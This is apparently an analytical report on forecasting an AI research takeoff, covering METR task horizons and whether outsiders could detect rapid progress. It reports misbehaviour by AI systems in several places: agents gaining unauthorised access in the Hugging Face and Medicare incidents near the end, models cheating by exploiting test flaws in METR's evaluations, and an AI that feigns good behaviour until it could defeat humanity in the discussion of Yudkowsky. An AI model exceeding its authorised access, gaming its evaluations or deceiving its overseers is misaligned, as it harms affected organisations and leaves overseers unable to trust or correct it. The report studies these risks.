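Mathematics is the best place to see what thinking alone can achieve, because proofs don't require experiments. In 2000, the Navier–Stokes problem became one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The mathematician Alain Connes said at the time that such problems were "totally inaccessible to computers", according to The Week's *Proof*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented an internal AI system's proof that the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down in a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

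More results followed in October. OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, which took an average of about three hours of AI reasoning each, according to the Croatian news site Monitor.hr's *Napokon računalo koje*. On 26 October it announced three more, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes:

- a proof in any number of dimensions of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a thin needle needs to turn around in (mathematicians had got as far as three dimensions)
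- a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems
- a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis

Some of these claims require more trust than others. OpenAI has published its work on the first two, but it is withholding the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof while a committee of five physicists decides whether it is correct. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the written paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge say OpenAI's proof took ideas from their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. If Buckmaster and Alpöge are right, AI contributed less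 to the result than it seems.

Even after allowing for all this, the results are good evidence that AI can outdo the best people at problems whose answers a computer can check. They don't show that any single AI thinks better than a great mathematician. If all 10,000 agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof worked for the full 88 hours, they did a century of round-the-clock work. Someone who agrees with Chollet could say that the agents succeeded because of their numbers and speed.

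Chess and mathematics also differ from most work in that the rules are complete, a failed attempt uses only computing time, and an AI can find out immediately whether it has succeeded. A company that sells a bad product may not learn why for months. Success in closed domains doesn't even carry over reliably to other technical work. OpenAI's agents still fail at most requests for some kinds of engineering, although those agents may not have used the same model that did the mathematical work.

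Gradualists such as Lambert already thought AI would do best where it has one clear number to improve, so the mathematical results are much less surprising on their view than on the view that AI can't go beyond what people have written.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues include this unevenness in their model of AI progress. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which make it useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so they could accelerate without broad capabilities doing the same.

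Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much they gain from better algorithms. Call the percentage gain in broad capability from 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency the pass-through. Broad capabilities undergo a self-sustaining acceleration if:

total elasticity + change in pass-through > 1

The total elasticity is defined as in their earlier condition, but with narrow capability in place of capability in general. The change in pass-through is the percentage change in it when efficiency rises by 1 per cent.

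Suppose the total elasticity is 1.3, so improvements in algorithms accelerate by themselves, but the pass-through from efficiency to broad capability falls by 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency. The sum is 0.8, and because this is below 1, growth in broad capability slows. By the time efficiency has quadrupled, it is growing about 1.5 times as fast as before, but the pass-through has halved, so broad capability is growing at about three-quarters of its original rate. A hospital using an AI company's models would see progress slow down even as the company's engineers saw their algorithms improve faster and faster.

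Cunningham and colleagues guess that the change in pass-through has been close to zero so far. Over many tenfold increases in training compute, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by about the same amount each time. This is only weak reassurance, because the index's benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check and companies collected new training data for many kinds of work over the same period. The pass-through could fall if algorithms improved much faster than companies could collect data.

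They admit that dividing capabilities cleanly into narrow and broad is a strong simplification. Coding, for example, is useful for AI research and also worth a lot to the rest of the economy, so even a narrow acceleration would have large effects outside AI companies.

### Learning from the real world

How far an AI's research skills would carry over to other work depends partly on how it learns. Toner and colleagues identify two main points of disagreement. One is sample efficiency, or how little data an AI needs to learn a new task. The other is serial experimentation, in which people use the result of each trial to decide what to try next.

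Suppose that learning to run a new kind of factory takes 24 month-long trials, one after another. Someone who thinks instantly would still need two years. An AI that learned four times as much from each trial would need only six months, but extra copies would help only if they could usefully run different trials at the same time. Simulations can avoid some of the waiting, as they already do in robotics, and so can automated laboratories, but nobody knows how many fields these methods will work in.

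Some participants in the workshop thought it obvious that an AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at many other things. Others thought it would need a lot of new data for each field. If the second group is right, people outside AI companies would have some time to respond after AI research is automated and before the largest effects on the world.

Tom Reed makes the strongest case for a long delay in his May essay *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He argues that AI can't become generally superintelligent inside a data centre because it needs slow and expensive contact with real problems. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An AI that improved itself against its own tests might keep raising its scores without getting much better at anything else.

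Reed's first reason is that AI gets good at what it practises. Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI, describes an engineer spending a week on an exercise to fix one observed failure. He thinks AI companies wouldn't buy so many exercises if skills transferred easily between tasks.

Reed also thinks companies lack the data to train AI on most jobs. Programmers have put vast amounts of code online, but for most other work the internet contains only descriptions and advice. He gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which writes persuasively about the board game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. Even a model that could learn from fewer examples would still need some examples of the work itself.

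Reed objects to the idea that AI could create its own practice data by simulation, because an AI can't grade its performance on a task it doesn't understand. Even in coding, the software's maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular benchmark. Some information doesn't exist until people act, such as which of two products customers will prefer. He compares this to spending weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, and finding his plans useless within minutes because the other players have their own.

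Reed's argument is strongest if the AI is in a data centre cut off from the world. But businesses and individuals already use AI companies' models for all kinds of work, and copies of a model can pool their experience. A thousand copies that each spent a month at a different firm would together collect about 83 years of experience, though this wouldn't shorten trials that have to happen in sequence. Reed admits that a company could recreate parts of the economy to collect data, but expects this to be slow and expensive. He says some of his claims are guesses. He doesn't think superintelligence is impossible, and he expects the world to look very different in 50 years.

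A better reply from people who expect a fast takeoff, which Cunningham and colleagues also consider, is that an AI skilled only at AI research might discover a much more efficient way of learning, including one that lets a model keep learning while people use it. An AI that learned this way could start work knowing little about running a hospital and learn quickly on the job, as a bright new employee does.

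Reed doubts that AI researchers could identify the best learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. He points out that evolution had such a range. But some testing is possible without new contact with the world. A company could remove everything about a language or a branch of chemistry from an AI's training data, then measure how much of that material the AI needs to master the subject. That would test learning in fields with good records, but wouldn't show whether the method works for jobs without them.

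Humans are some evidence that learning ability can be general, since people can learn to fly aeroplanes and do calculus even though evolution did not select our ancestors for either skill. People also spend about twenty years in contact with the real world before they are given important responsibilities, which fits Reed's argument. The two sides could agree on this and still disagree about how much of those twenty years a better learner could skip.

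### Whether lessons from weaker AI would still apply

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even thorough testing of weaker systems would prepare us for stronger ones. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish the time before AI can defeat humanity from the time after. People can test safety methods only in the earlier period, and if a method that worked in those tests fails later, there may be nobody left to correct it. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but usually can't repair in space.

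One reason to expect such failures is that an AI might behave well only until it could win a fight, a kind of deception Yudkowsky worries about. Another is that a stronger AI would have options that never came up in testing.

Christiano accepts that safety methods have to work the first time an AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe, but he argues that people can learn from experiments and failures before then. If progress is continuous, the first AI able to defeat humanity will be only slightly more capable than one people have already studied. Researchers can also provoke deception in weaker AI and practise detecting it.

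Christiano's reply is good if people have time to use what they learn. If a new generation of AI arrived every six months, they would have six months to study each one. If full automation produced ten generations in a year, they would have about five weeks for each, even if every step was small. The reply is therefore much weaker if takeoff is steep, but Yudkowsky and Soares's warning gives no independent reason to expect a steep takeoff.

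The warning, like Yudkowsky's point about the Federal Reserve, is also a reason to distrust present trends. This is a bigger problem for forecasters who predict a fast takeoff by extrapolating today's uplift figures than for Yudkowsky, who doesn't rely on them.

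## What the shortening doubling times of task horizons show

Forecasters most often extrapolate METR's task horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled people's working time, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days counting only models released since 2024. A feedback loop in AI research would shorten the doubling time, but the shortening alone does not show that such a loop has begun.

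### How METR measures a horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. Its current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. These people know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

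Each AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates success to length. The curve has the form:

success rate = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model would complete 94 per cent of one-hour tasks, 80 per cent of four-hour tasks, 50 per cent of 16-hour tasks and 33 per cent of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, a measure METR also reports, would be four hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is close to this example. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and Naam gives its 80% horizon as four hours.

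A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. The AI usually works several times faster than that. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the AI's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first tested it. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

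The steps of a long task must also depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour. METR wants tasks like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals the next problem.

### The published doubling times

METR published figures for its original suite of 170 tasks and for the larger one that replaced it in January 2026.

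| Estimate | Models covered | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| METR, original suite | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| METR, original suite | since 2023 | 165 days |
| METR, original suite | since 2024 | 109 days |
| METR, larger suite | since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, larger suite | since 2024 | 89 days |
| AI Futures Project, AISI and Anthropic, April to June 2026 | recent models | about 4 months (roughly 120 days) |

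METR's figures describe the same history from different starting points. The 196-day figure includes the recent models, so the earlier pace must have been slower and the contrast with recent years is larger than it looks. But the three windows don't show a doubling time that kept falling, and the later estimates, of about four months, are longer than 89 days. These estimates aren't strictly comparable, because AISI's is for the 80% horizon and METR corrected a modelling mistake in March that had made recent horizons up to 20 per cent too long. The later estimates are more consistent with one change of pace, from about seven months to about four, than with a continuing acceleration.

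METR's latest update, from 20 November, supports the same conclusion. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. On an exponential trend, each doubling takes as long as the last.

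### What a feedback loop would have to do

If compute and algorithmic efficiency grow at steady rates, and each doubling of the horizon requires the same proportional increase in effective compute, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. AI that helps researchers find better algorithms would shorten these intervals. AI with a longer horizon should help more, so the next interval should be shorter still.

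Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four requires progress 1.75 times as fast. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which estimates the speedup as uplift to the power 0.55, researchers would need an uplift of about 2.8 from AI. This assumes that better algorithms produce all the gains. If half of them come from growth in training compute, which the uplift wouldn't speed up, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast, and the uplift would have to be about 5.

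### When the speed-up began

Epoch AI has found a similar acceleration in its Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by around 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 before. Naam says that among the models METR has tested, about five points on the index correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon. The horizon would therefore double every seven and a half months at 8 points a year, and every four months at 15. METR and Epoch have probably measured the same speed-up in different units, so their results shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence.

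The date is a serious problem for the feedback explanation. On METR's larger suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had about five. Few programmers were using coding agents then. In METR's randomised trial nearly a year later, experienced programmers worked about 20 per cent more slowly with AI. AI could not have given an uplift of 3 to 5 in the spring of 2024. Epoch's date could be wrong by some months, since scores are noisy, but the explanation would fail even if the date were off by a year.

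A loop could still have taken over later, but then the best scores across the industry should have sped up again, and there is little sign of that. According to the figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's version of the index has risen only about 17 per cent faster than Epoch's. Because the two versions differ, that gap is too small to establish a second acceleration.

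Anthropic is the best candidate for a company whose progress AI tools have sped up. The Indian Express reports that METR, using Anthropic's own version of the index, estimated that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Researchers were using coding agents heavily by then, so the timing is consistent with the agents having contributed.

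Much of this result depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support an argument for a single jump at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. METR's figure is also higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5 because it includes the unreleased models.

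Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals.

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from settling this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who was alarmed by the findings, agreed that the debate urgently needs far more and better evidence. The result still deserves more weight than the shorter doubling times, because it covers a period when AI could plausibly have made the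 difference.

### Other reasons for shorter doublings

AI companies have been spending money at a faster rate. Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Higher revenue lets companies buy more chips. Naam reports that Garicano and Imas attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, though their analysis doesn't determine how much AI contributed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration, but that finding covers only one company after October 2025, not the industry's earlier speed-up.

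Companies began using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and gets a reward when it succeeds, to train models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024, a few months after Epoch's date. This training may have produced a temporary burst of progress. A company that spends 1 per cent of its training budget on reinforcement learning can increase that spending tenfold while raising its total costs by only 9 per cent. Once reinforcement learning takes up half the budget, another tenfold increase would raise total costs to five and a half times their previous level. If the burst came from the cheap early increases, progress should slow as they run out, whereas a feedback loop should keep speeding it up.

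The shortening may partly reflect practice on the kind of task METR uses. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and METR's suite consists of such tasks. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Its November update included work that needs judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

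A rough estimate from OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks has the 50% horizon growing much faster than the 80% horizon. OpenAI reported success rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to those rates, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March 2026 and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, close to METR's trend. Over the same period, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes.

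The calculation uses only four numbers, extends the curve well below the task lengths those numbers cover, and ignores any change in which tasks researchers hand over. Still, it suggests why Naam, who uses the 80% horizon, finds that progress on real work has been dramatically slower than the forecasts, while someone using the 50% horizon would find much less to dispute. On METR's own suite, the two horizons have grown at similar rates.

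When METR replaced its task suite, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55 per cent, from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57 per cent, though the models were the same. Lower horizons for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper, which is why the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. The original suite also showed most of the speed-up, so the change of suite can't explain that part. METR thinks the new suite is better, but acknowledges that its tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

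In October, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined METR's data on 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Fithian found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Above that range, difficulty rises steadily again. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one than from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

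The best models crossed this easy stretch soon after the start of METR's 2024 window. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in February 2025, a doubling every 2.5 months. The horizon then doubled about every 3.7 months until Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025. Comparisons between single models are rough, but these suggest that part of the 89-day figure comes from a stretch that AI can cross only once. The later pace was still much faster than a doubling every seven months.

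Doubling times could shorten because each doubling takes fewer new skills. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the task horizon, suggested that agents struggle more with linking many steps together than with single steps. If an AI has the skills it needs but a 1 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, it will finish about half of all 69-hour tasks. Halving the chance of a mistake doubles the horizon to 138 hours. If the AI learned to notice and repair nearly all its mistakes, its horizon could rise sharply while its other skills barely improved.

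Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year project without learning much, whereas a person who can write a paragraph may be unable to write an essay. If AI is similar, doubling times could keep shrinking even if research continued at a constant pace. Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily above thirty minutes, which doesn't support this idea, but the suite has few tasks long enough to test it. The idea is also a reason for concern, since AI might become able to do very long projects sooner than a straight extrapolation implies, even without a feedback loop.

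### How little the longest horizons tell us

METR's measurements are least reliable for the newest models. Only 31 tasks in the larger suite take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. In a progress report the next month, METR (2026) described even this suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do almost everything in it. It has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

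The confidence intervals on task horizons are wide. METR's interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised the possibility that the recent acceleration was a statistical artefact.

These intervals are consistent with very different recent doubling times. METR estimated a horizon of 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 and tested Mythos Preview about four months after Opus 4.5 came out. The doubling time over that period was six months if Mythos Preview's true horizon was 8.5 hours, two and a half months if it was 16 hours, and five weeks if it was 55 hours. Allowing for the uncertainty in Opus 4.5's horizon would widen the range further.

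Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. In June, METR gave three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated, and didn't regard the figures as robust. For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks, completes four without cheating, passes two by exploiting a flaw in the test, and fails four. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if METR excludes those attempts, and 60 per cent if they count as successes. With a b of 1, its horizon would be about 13, 20 or 30 hours respectively.

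The estimated doubling time is more robust than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. An error shared by every task could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, which makes sense because if people actually needed twice as long for every task, every horizon would double and the time between doublings would stay the same.

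If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are. METR would then underestimate the horizons of the best models and overestimate the doubling time. This possible bias remains untested, though ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check.

### Steady and shrinking doublings compared

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours today. On one curve, the horizon doubles every four months. On the other, the first doubling also takes four months, but each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so the second takes 3.6 months and the third about 3.2.

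| Months from now | Steady doublings (hours) | Shrinking doublings (hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45 | 47 | 1.03 |
| 12 | 128 | 167 | 1.3 |
| 18 | 360 | 820 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 1,020 | 6,600 | 6.5 |

After a year, both curves give task horizons of three or four weeks of full-time work, and they differ by about a week. After two years, one gives a horizon of half a year of work and the other more than three years. The top of METR's interval for Mythos Preview was about 6.5 times the bottom, so the curves take two years to differ by the same factor.

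The curves diverge widely in the long run. After 40 months the shrinking doublings would add up to an infinite horizon, which can't literally happen but shows how quickly the curve eventually rises. During the first year, though, the only clue would be that the third doubling arrived about five weeks early, and a delay of a few weeks in one company's release could hide that. METR also needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, often publishes much later, and skips some models. Its list, updated on 8 May 2026, had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

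Using many models instead of one would narrow the uncertainty, and errors that affect every model equally would cancel out. But METR would still have few reliable tasks in the range where the curves separate. And even if a longer series showed that doubling times were shortening, the rival explanations would still apply.

### Adjusting for what companies put in

A better measure would compare the growth of the horizon with the growth of the people, training compute and experimental compute used to achieve it. Suppose a company doubles these inputs in one year and the horizon doubles three times. The next year it quadruples its inputs and the horizon doubles six times. METR's chart would show the doubling time falling from four months to two, but the horizon would still have doubled three times for each doubling of inputs, so the extra inputs could explain the whole acceleration. If the company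 had only doubled its inputs in the second year and the horizon had still doubled six times, something other than the quantity of inputs would have improved.

Revenue growth gives a crude version of this measure. If the horizon has doubled every four months since the start of 2024, it has doubled three times a year. On Todd's figures, revenue doubled about 1.7 times in 2024 and 2.2 times in 2025, and was on course to double three times in 2026. The horizon therefore doubled 1.8 times for each doubling of revenue in 2024, 1.3 times in 2025 and, if both trends hold, once in 2026. This decline is consistent with Garicano and Imas's finding that each step costs more than the last, whereas a strengthening loop should raise the ratio if nothing else changed. Revenue is a poor substitute for research spending, because investors pay for chips years before customers do, and a company can use new revenue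 to serve customers instead of doing research.

Even a good data series on the task horizon gained per unit of input would be hard to interpret. If the gain per unit stayed the same, AI might still be helping a great deal by making up for ideas that were getting harder to find. If it rose, the cause could be AI's labour, an unusually good human idea, or longer tasks that required few new skills. To isolate AI's share, a company would have to compare teams that used AI with similar teams that didn't. Any feedback loop it found might still be too weak to sustain itself without extra inputs.

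The comparison also depends on correctly counting the computing power used to run AI. If a company moves chips from experiments to running coding agents, its total computing power stays the same, even though its agents' activity may have grown a hundredfold. The series would need monthly figures for both uses, which AI companies don't publish.

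## Whether people outside the laboratories would see a rapid takeoff

AI companies alone hold many of the records that would reveal a feedback loop. Toner and colleagues warn that AI research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to act outside the company and suddenly have a very large impact. The opposing argument is that a takeoff could not stay hidden, because it would need chips, electricity, money and customers, and too many employees would know about it.

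### Why a takeoff might stay hidden

AI companies often use a new model in their own work before they sell it, a practice called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives two reasons why companies might one day stop selling their best models. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers these companies have, so a company might earn more by using a model that could do their job than by selling it. Rivals can also learn from any model they can buy. If the first company to build human-level AI could expect to take most of the market, it would have good reason to keep the model from its competitors.

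Stix and colleagues admit that they found little evidence of companies keeping models private to get ahead in research. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. These gaps show that a company can keep a strong model private for half a year or longer, but not that any company did so to get ahead in research. OpenAI said it held back Voice Engine out of caution.

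Outsiders may also underestimate a model after its release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that companies often use internal versions that lack the public version's safeguards and comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to edit the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Tests of the public version therefore measure a weaker system than the one that does the research.

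### Why it would be hard to hide

If Reed is right that AI needs practice on real problems, a company that had automated its AI research would still have to put its AI to work in hospitals, factories and law firms to make it superintelligent at most things, and people there would notice how good it had become. But the AI could first become far better than people at AI research without involving anyone outside the company.

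Chips are harder to hide than software. Suppose a company uses 70 per cent of its chips to serve customers and 30 per cent for research. It could more than triple its research compute by moving every chip to research, but its customers would lose service at once. If it cut the customers' share to 60 per cent, research would get a third more compute, and customers might notice only slightly stricter limits on use.

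How visible a takeoff would be depends partly on how badly research needs chips. If chips are the bottleneck, a company has to buy more of them, which makes the takeoff slower and easier to see. A software intelligence explosion would need few extra chips, so the fastest kind of takeoff would also be the hardest to see from outside.

Competition has a similar weakness as a safeguard. When several companies are close together, one that holds back its best model loses customers to a rival that doesn't. But a company that has suddenly leapt far ahead is under the least pressure to release its best model, because it can sell an older one and still have the best product on the market.

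### What outsiders can watch

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and its effects. They suggest that outsiders working from public sources start with two of them, how many researchers each company has and how each company divides its compute between activities. Most of the others require a company's cooperation. Outsiders also have several cruder signals.

Model releases show what a company could do weeks or months earlier. A long gap between releases may not mean slow progress, because a company may be holding a model back for safety or waiting for officials. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. The group campaigns for regulation, so its claim needs checking, but if it is right, release dates partly reflect government decisions.

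Benchmark scores usually come out with a model's release or after it. They can still give early warning, since AI has to be able to do a task before companies can rely on it. But scores stop rising once a model has saturated a test, and Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had already saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Companies can also leave out results that make them look weak.

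Revenue figures reach the public weeks or months late and cover only the models on sale. They could be badly misleading during a takeoff. If a company moved chips from serving customers to automated research, its sales growth might slow just as its research sped up, and outsiders might conclude that AI progress was slowing.

**Data-centre power** is the earliest signal, because a company needs land, permits and a grid connection long before it can switch on any chips. It shows how much computing a company will have but not how it will be used. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are answering customers' questions or running a million AI researchers, so Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide their compute. OpenAI's report that its internal coding use had grown a hundredfold in six months shows how quickly this split can change, but outsiders know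 about the growth only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

**Hiring** would probably change late. Even as AI takes over some of the research, a company may want more researchers, because AI makes people more productive at the steps that still need them. Toner and colleagues add that if AI took over quickly, researchers could have little work left long before their employer changed its hiring. Headcount can also fall for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of money.

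**Staff statements** can become public within days. In private conversations, including some at CSET's workshop, people from leading companies confirmed that heavy use of AI tools was real and not just marketing. Staff are much less reliable at judging how much difference the tools make, as METR's early trial showed, and someone on one team may not know how fast the rest of the company is moving.

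When an AI does something it shouldn't outside the company, the incident shows what AI can do when its controls fail, but it provides very little evidence about the speed of research. An AI capable of hiding its actions might also cause fewer visible incidents as it improved.

### What a delay costs

The progress that outsiders miss equals the delay before they hear of it multiplied by the pace of research. At today's pace, a three-month delay hides three months of progress. If research ran ten times as fast, the same delay would hide what now takes 30 months. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is rising by about 14 points a year, so a three-month delay leaves outsiders about 3.5 points behind. If the score sped up in proportion to research, they would be about 35 points behind, more than twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

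Research probably wouldn't become ten times as fast all at once. Suppose its pace doubles every two months and has just reached ten times today's. If outsiders see results three months late, they miss about 19 months' worth of progress at today's pace, rather than 30, because research was slower when the delay began. They would also underestimate the current speed. Their latest evidence would show research running about 3.5 times as fast as today, so they might think they had much longer to respond than they did.

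The delay before release matters most if the takeoff is short. In the imagined scenario described earlier, superintelligence arrives four months after full automation. If the company kept new models private for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, it would have superintelligence two months before the public saw the model that had automated its research.

### How much outsiders saw in 2026

Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by March 2026, when the company surveyed them about it. METR tested an early version that month and added the result to its public chart on 8 May. In August, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI had paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls. That work was therefore under way by 7 August, and the first customers got the model on 3 September. In both cases, outsiders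 knew about the model within a few months, largely because the companies chose to tell them.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of what release dates miss. *AI Round-Up* (2026), from the London law firm Fladgate, reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model at the end of September over safety concerns. Someone who followed only releases would have seen GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks later, with no sign of the model in between. Cancelling a release doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model in its own research.

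METR's assessment of Anthropic is the clearest test of whether outsiders can see the pace of research. On Mowshowitz's reading, the evidence against a single jump at Mythos came from unreleased models. The public could learn this only because Anthropic had given METR access. This shows that outsiders can reach the wrong conclusion about a company's progress from its public models, but not that Anthropic was hiding a takeoff.

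Incidents instead test whether people notice when AI acts outside the laboratory. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and press accounts in August, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed it within days and disclosed it on 16 July. For about a week, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that they probably were.

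The other incident took much longer to come out. Fladgate reports that in June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The country's prime minister disclosed this on 23 September. The public may know about only a small fraction of such events. Fladgate cites an Axios finding that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds.

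The table shows how much research each delay would have hidden if progress had been ten times as fast as it is now.

| What outsiders had to wait for | Delay in 2026 | Research hidden at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents | 7 to 9 days | 10 to 13 weeks' worth |
| GPT-6 Astra's first customers, after the first public report of internal work | 27 days | 9 months' worth |
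| METR's public score for Mythos Preview, after its test | 5 to 10 weeks | 1 to 2 years' worth |
| News of the Medicare access | 12 to 16 weeks | 2.3 to 3.1 years' worth |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a minimum, because internal work had begun before anyone reported it. These delays would matter a great deal if the whole change took a few months, but little if research took years to speed up.

### What companies have to disclose

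California's law on advanced AI, known as SB 53, came into force in January 2026 and is the first of three state laws on the subject. Kwon and Casper explain that it requires large developers to publish a framework covering catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of any assessments they have made of those risks. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

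The public doesn't see the quarterly summaries. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators made them confidential and removed assessments of internally used models from the bill's public disclosure rules. They also limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause harm, so a company may not have to report some break-ins that hurt nobody. The CalMatters summary of the bill also mentions an exemption from the state's public records law.

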